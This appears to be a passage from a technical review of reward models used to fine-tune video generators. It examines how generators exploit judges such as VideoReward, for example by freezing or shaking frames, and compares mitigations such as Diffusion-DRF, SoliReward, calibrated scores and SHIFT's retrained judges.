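- It learned to score the original above fabricated motion, which the researchers made by shifting each frame by up to six pixels and rotating it by up to two degrees, at random.
- An anchor kept its scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of the old model, so that it would not forget what people like about a video apart from motion.

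On VE-Bench, the finished model ranked the original first every time. It also preferred the original in 91% to 100% of comparisons with three kinds of suppression that it had not seen in training. The researchers then removed one component at a time. The last column is the rank correlation with human quality ratings:

| Version | Original preferred to hold-2 | Original preferred to fabricated motion | Correlation with human ratings |
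|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fabricated-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The third row shows why a reward for more movement could also be exploited. That version could not tell real movement from random shaking, even though it recognised every hold-2 clip and so appeared to solve the frozen-video problem. A generator trained against it might learn to make the picture shake, which is easier than animating a person walking. This is a prediction, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a generator against this version. An optical-flow reward that measures only how far pixels travel has the same weakness.

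People don't want more movement. Across the VE-Bench edits, human ratings had almost no correlation with the amount of movement (−0.09), but a correlation of 0.40 with how closely an edit followed the source video's movement.

The complete model is less reliable on kinds of fabricated motion it hasn't seen. Some clips in the survey had smooth motion taken from a different video. People preferred the original every time, and the model agreed with them in 77% of cases.

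Fine-tuning against the complete model increased movement by 1% on UniVideo, again counting only videos with real movement, and by 9% on CogVideoX-2b. Both tests were small. The CogVideoX-2b test used eight source videos, and the p-value reported for UniVideo (0.016) is what six wins out of six would give. The model also takes the source video as an input, which shows how much movement an edit should keep, whereas a text-to-video judge has only the prompt, which may not specify this.

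## When the scores stay high and the video gets worse

In the frame-holding test, VideoReward's motion score rose as clips froze, but its text-alignment score fell, so a developer could still have noticed the damage. Separate scores can reveal this kind of trade, where one score rises while another falls. In a shared failure, the generator starts producing videos unlike those in the judge's training data, and a developer can't detect the problem from the scores because they all stay high as the videos get worse.

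The same training run can look like a trade between dimensions on some prompts and a failure of every score on others. In Liu and colleagues' failed Flow-DPO run, text alignment fell on VideoGen-Eval prompts, but on VBench prompts none of the three scores showed the damage. Score floors and minimum-score rewards can't help in the second case because they respond only when some score is low.

### Why scores from one model err together

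VideoReward's three scores share most of their network, their training videos and their annotators. If the vision encoder represents a new kind of artifact as fine detail, VQ and MQ can both rise. A video unlike any of the training videos is out of distribution for all three scores. If annotators favour clean, nearly still clips, that preference can affect both the VQ and MQ labels.

Suppose each of three scores is too high for 10% of a generator's videos. If the errors are independent, all three scores are too high for only one video in 1,000, but if the errors always coincide, the rate is one in 10. Accuracy figures for the separate scores can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show how often the scores are wrong about the same video.

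Independent errors help, but they don't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. Suppose that each score is one point too high for the videos that all three overrate, that the reward is the sum of the scores, and that all other videos get equal, correct scores. The ideal solution of the fine-tuning objective then gives the overrated videos these shares of the generator's output:

| KL penalty weight β | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
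|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 98% |
| 0.25 | over 99% | over 99% |

When the reward dimensions have independent errors, the generator has to move further from its starting point before overrated videos make up most of its output, but this still happens if the penalty for moving is weak enough.

Separate models may share fewer mistakes if they have different training data and networks. LongCat-Video's reward uses separate judges, but two of them started from VideoReward and may share its mistakes. Different networks can also learn the same bias from people, as the four image judges that favoured attractive faces probably did.

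### The warning from VideoReward's developers

Liu and colleagues list shared failure among the limitations of their model, VideoReward. They write that it can keep giving high scores when people see a marked drop in quality. They give no figures for how often or how soon this happens.

They blame the reward's differentiability, which lets a program calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score. That makes a reward model easier to exploit, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Flow-DPO never sends VideoReward's gradients to the generator and still led to reward hacking and, in long runs, to damaged videos.

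For future work, they suggest a judge that estimates its own uncertainty, more varied training data for the judge, and continued training of the generator on high-quality videos. An uncertainty estimate could especially help with shared failure, since a developer could discount high scores on unfamiliar videos, but the estimate would have to be reliable on those videos.

### Feedback by aspect from a frozen model

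*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares several judges over long training runs. Its own method uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM from the maze study, and leaves it frozen, so that its weights never change. The generator is Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. Training works as follows:

1. A language model breaks each prompt into its elements, such as objects, people and actions, and turns them into yes-or-no questions about text alignment, physical realism and visual quality.
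2. The VLM writes a reference answer to each question in advance, consisting of a yes and a short explanation. For physical realism and visual quality, it bases the answer on a real video that matches the prompt. The researchers keep only prompts for which every answer is yes.
3. The generator makes a video for the prompt, and the VLM receives 10 of its 49 frames. For physical realism and visual quality, it also receives frames from the real video.
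4. A program calculates how probable the VLM finds the reference answer, word by word, given the new video.
5. The gradient of that probability passes back through the last 4 of 25 denoising steps and changes the generator.

Training minimises the average of

−log p(next word | video, question, earlier words of the reference answer)

A generator therefore gains by making a video that would lead the VLM to answer yes and give the reference explanation. The VLM always continues from the reference answer rather than from its own earlier words, so an early mistake doesn't spread through the rest of the answer.

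The researchers tracked the generator on VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark than VBench. It uses 1,013 prompts and averages scores for creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. Training on PickScore, an image judge with a single score, soon pushed the average far below the original generator's. With VideoReward, the average rose at first and then declined. *Diffusion-DRF* classes VideoReward as a single-score reward, so its three scores were presumably combined into one number for training. With the frozen VLM's feedback on three aspects, the average stayed above the original generator's throughout the published curve.

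The scores at each method's best checkpoint were:

| Reward | Overall | Creativity | Physics | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 51.13 | 29.5 |
| VideoReward | 53.55 | 49.64 | 54.26 | 52.4 |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.85 | 64.4 |

Diversity, which measures how much the videos differ from one another, fell by half with PickScore, a sign that the generator had settled on a narrow style. The generator trained on VideoReward had lost about four points of creativity even at its best checkpoint, though its overall score was slightly higher.

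The method delays the decline but does not prevent it. Its best checkpoint came at step 1,500, compared with step 500 for VideoReward, so it allows more useful training. *Diffusion-DRF* reports that the generator still collapses after about 3,000 steps.

VBench-2.0 also relies partly on learned judges, although none of them is the VLM used in training. In a blind study, 16 people judged whether videos from the fine-tuned generator or the original better matched the prompts. They preferred the fine-tuned generator in 29% of comparisons and the original in 17%, and called the rest ties. The study didn't include the generator trained on VideoReward.

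### Aspects or a frozen judge?

*Diffusion-DRF* offers two explanations for its stability. Training a general model to predict preference scores may weaken its wider understanding of video, while freezing the model preserves that understanding. Feedback on several aspects of a video may also be harder to exploit than a single judgment.

Freezing the VLM isn't enough to keep training stable. The researchers also trained the generator with the same frozen VLM but only one question, whether the video matches the prompt, and that run was as unstable as the one with VideoReward.

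Asking about separate aspects isn't enough either. The table shows VBench-2.0 scores for versions that use the same frozen VLM:

| Feedback | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.99 |
| One yes-or-no question | 53.70 |
| Three aspects, yes or no only | 53.02 |
| Three aspects, yes or no, with real videos | 53.30 |
| Three aspects, with explanations but no real videos | 53.15 |
| Three aspects, with explanations and real videos | 55.38 |

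Training on three aspects with plain yes-or-no answers and no real videos did no better than no training, given that repeated runs of the complete method varied by about 0.26 points. It also scored lower than training on the single question. The large gain appeared only when the VLM had real videos for comparison and training used its explanations. The pattern was the same with a second set of training videos, where the complete method reached 55.15 and no partial version exceeded 53.54.

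The aspects still seem to contribute to the complete method. Asking about only one aspect gave scores of 52.15 for text alignment, 52.45 for visual quality and 51.81 for physical realism, all below the original's. *Diffusion-DRF* reports that every pair of aspects beat the original and that all three together did best. But the reported total for visual quality with physical realism is 53.20, while its five component scores average only 52.41. The components for the version with yes-or-no answers and real videos don't match its total either, and four of the five are identical to those of another run. These discrepancies don't affect the complete method's result, but they make the small differences between versions less trustworthy.

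The scores also don't test stability directly. *Diffusion-DRF* shows long training curves for the single question and for the complete method, but not for three aspects with yes-or-no answers. The results suggest that the aspects help when combined with explanations and real videos, and that neither the aspects nor freezing alone explains the stability.

A further experiment does suggest that questions to one network can fail differently. The researchers damaged parts of 200 clips with blur, noise or a short freeze, in places that the captions either described or left out. They then measured how strongly the reward's gradient concentrated on the damaged region, where 1.0 means no concentration:

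| Questions | Damage to something in the caption | Damage to an unmentioned background |
|---|---|---|
| Text alignment | 2.34 | 1.05 |
| Physical realism | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Visual quality | 2.12 | 2.15 |

Damaging a background that the caption didn't mention hardly changed the scores on the text-alignment questions, but it did change the scores on the other questions. The three kinds of feedback therefore miss different defects, even though they share a network. But the researchers chose these defects, and fine-tuning may produce one that none of the questions detects.

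### Several rewards delay the exploit

A mixture of rewards should resist exploitation best when the rewards work in very different ways. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested such a mixture on image generators. It combined GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects named in the prompt, in the right number and colour, with HPS, a model trained to predict human preferences.

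When GenEval was the only reward, the generator soon learned to draw the requested objects in simplified scenes with little or no background. This raised the score because GenEval doesn't check the background. Adding HPS produced richer scenes that still contained the right objects. Liang and colleagues report that the second reward made reward hacking milder and delayed it, but with enough training the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts. They therefore recommend stopping training early.

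They make a similar point about the KL penalty, which mainly delayed the hacking. It slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it produced images with similar hacking once they reached similar rewards.

The same test would be useful for the second reward, because mixing rewards also slows the optimisation of each one. Training the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone raised its GenEval score to 0.976 in 300 iterations, while training it on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together raised the score to 0.924. Some of the protection may therefore come from optimising GenEval less. Liang and colleagues show the benefit of the second reward with example images and don't compare the runs at equal GenEval scores.

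GenEval and HPS also have much less in common than VideoReward's three scores, which all come from one network. If two such different rewards only delay reward hacking, VideoReward's three scores are unlikely to prevent it. The evidence comes from still images, though, so it can't show how long the delay would be for video.

### SoliReward: removing peaks within a score

A developer can also change the judge so that it has fewer errors to exploit. SoliReward does this within a single score. Lian and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training teaches the judge to score good videos above bad ones, but not how to score good videos relative to each other. The judge can then give unusually high scores to good videos that share some irrelevant feature, and the generator learns to produce that feature.

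Their annotators mark each video pass or fail on one criterion instead of comparing two videos. In a test, five annotators agreed on 77% of these labels and 55% of comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49 for the labels and 0.35 for the comparisons. Liu and colleagues found comparisons more useful than ratings, but their ratings used a five-point scale rather than pass or fail, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

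Training pairs passing videos with failing ones, even from different prompts, and uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula to put the passing video higher. It also pairs passing videos with each other. If their scores differ by d, the loss for such a pair is

−½ · log σ(d) − ½ · log σ(−d)

The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal, 1.13 when they are two points apart and 2.02 when they are four points apart, so training pulls the scores of good videos together. One failing video may be much worse than another, so Lian and colleagues don't pair failing videos in this way, although VideoReward's treatment of ties can.

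The effect on GRPO depends on what else is in the group. Suppose that one of four videos fails and the other three pass, but one of the passing videos has a feature that the judge overrates:

| Video | Score before | Advantage before | Score after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | −2 | −1.31 | −2 | −1.72 |
| Passes | 1 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Passes | 1 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Passes, overrated feature | 5 | 1.51 | 1.4 | 0.77 |

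Lowering the peak halves the overrated video's advantage, and training then reinforces the ordinary good videos too. Lian and colleagues also measured smaller advantages for the top-ranked videos. But if all four videos pass, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1.4, because GRPO divides by the group's spread. So the protection weakens as the generator improves and fewer videos fail, unless the developer uses a divisor like LongCat-Video's.

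The team fine-tuned HunyuanVideo on SoliReward's score for physical plausibility and undistorted subjects. For comparison, it also trained the generator with a version of SoliReward that lacked the new pairs, and with VideoReward's MQ:

| Judge used in training | VBench-2.0 human fidelity | VideoReward's MQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoReward's MQ | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward without pairs of passing videos | 0.869 | 0.172 |
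| SoliReward | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Adding the pairs improved human fidelity, which measures whether people look right, although the judge's accuracy barely changed (77.6% against 78.3%). This supports the view that the shape of a score matters as well as its accuracy.

The comparison with VideoReward is harder to interpret. The generator trained on MQ finished with a lower MQ than the one trained on SoliReward, so it evidently hadn't exploited MQ very far. It may have learned less in that run. A higher MQ is also weak evidence of better motion, because MQ tends to be higher for frozen clips and the comparison doesn't measure how much the videos moved.

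SoliReward also replaces VideoReward's way of reading out a score. It uses a learned query vector to collect information from several layers of the VLM in turn, then adds the result to a summary of the last layer. On videos from generators absent from the training data, this design had 80.1% accuracy on plausibility and distortion, compared with 73.6% for a version with a special token like VideoReward's. The difference was smaller for text alignment (60.3% against 58.4%).

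None of this depends on separate dimensions, since SoliReward gives one score. Lian and colleagues suggest adding more queries to produce several. SoliReward's loss could reduce the peaks in each of VideoReward's scores, but those scores could still share an error.

### Calibrated distributions of scores

In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to improve the human ratings. They use Video-Bench, where four annotators rated each video on nine dimensions. They work with two of these dimensions, whether the video shows the requested action and how good its motion effects are. They first select the videos on which all four annotators agreed, or only one differed, by a single point. These made up 71% of the videos for action and 57% for motion. They then train a VLM on these videos and use it to rescore the rest.

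The judge learns from the corrected ratings. For both dimensions, it predicts a distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. Its training loss includes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

Zhai and colleagues want the judge's distribution to express the uncertainty in human preferences, but their loss penalizes spread. The target for each video is a single corrected score, and a distribution matches a single score best when it has no spread. Training therefore favors a narrow distribution, even for videos on which people disagreed, so the spread can't warn a developer about unfamiliar videos.

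Calibration improved the judge's measured accuracy only slightly. Accuracy without ties rose from 80.30% to 83.33% on action and from 86.36% to 87.88% on motion. These percentages fit a test with 66 untied pairs, which would mean the judge got two more pairs right on action and one more on motion.

Zhai and colleagues also replace GRPO's KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty on the distance between the new and original generators. The table shows the effect on Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, with the average taken over seven measures of motion, content and consistency:

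| Penalty | Average | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.97 | 36.29 | 88.98 |
| KL | 68.02 | 36.50 | 89.05 |
| Wasserstein | 69.58 | 36.48 | 91.90 |

The Wasserstein penalty raised the average by about 1.6 points without reducing movement. Replacing the judge trained on raw ratings with the calibrated one also raised the average by about one point in each of two other GRPO methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The full method improved the averages of CogVideoX-2B and ModelScope as well, although subject consistency fell slightly, from 87.35 to 86.45 for CogVideoX-2B and from 82.12 to 80.25 for ModelScope.

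The method keeps two dimensions separate, but no experiment compares them with a single score, so we can't tell whether the separation caused the gains. Zhai and colleagues also don't report a run long enough to show whether reward hacking eventually appears. Their calibration mainly removes disagreement between annotators, so a preference that all four share, such as one for clean, still clips, would remain in the corrected scores.

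### Retraining the judge with the generator

*SHIFT* addresses shared failure more directly by updating the judge on the generator's newest videos, as CORE does. Its judges learn to distinguish real videos from generated ones, without any human ratings. The reward is the judge's log-odds that a video is real. For an ideal judge trained on equal numbers of both, this equals

reward = log(probability of the video among real videos / its probability among generated ones)

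Suppose a visual artifact appears in 0.1% of real videos and 5% of generated ones. An ideal judge that used only this artifact would give a video containing it a reward of −3.9. If the generator learned to produce the artifact in half its videos, retraining the judge would lower that reward to −6.2. A fixed judge that overrated the artifact would keep rewarding it however common it became.

*SHIFT* uses two judges of motion. The short-range judge receives a map of how much each pixel's brightness differs from the value predicted by the estimated movement between neighbouring frames. The long-range judge follows randomly chosen points through the whole clip. The generator trains on its own videos, weighted by their advantages, and on real videos, much as Liu and colleagues suggest.

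The researchers tested the parts on Stable Video Diffusion, a generator that animates a starting image. Appearance and motion are averages of VBench measures. FVD, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and lower is better:

| Judges | Retrained during fine-tuning | Appearance | Motion | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | 83.68 | 85.89 | 395.87 |
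| Short-range | No | 82.53 | 87.18 | 472.20 |
| Short-range | Yes | 83.06 | 87.28 | 451.20 |
| Short-range and long-range | No | 82.48 | 89.31 | 460.00 |
| Short-range and long-range | Yes | 83.63 | 86.98 | 401.76 |

Without retraining, adding the long-range judge improved motion but did not improve appearance, which neither judge scores directly. Retraining recovered part of the lost appearance quality with one judge and nearly all of it with both, so the benefit of retraining doesn't depend on having separate dimensions.

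Retraining also removed more than half of the motion gain in the version with both judges. The final generator was about one point better than the original on motion, but almost identical on appearance and FVD. On the larger generator Wan2.2, the whole method only raised VBench's overall score from 86.27 to 86.40. So *SHIFT* is better evidence that retraining prevents damage than that it allows large improvements.

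Applying the same idea to VideoReward would take more human labor. *SHIFT* can label its new training videos automatically because each is already known to be real or generated. VideoReward's scores depend on human comparisons, so keeping all three up to date would require people to judge the generator's latest videos on each dimension. Real videos could serve as examples of good visual quality and motion, but they may not match a given prompt.
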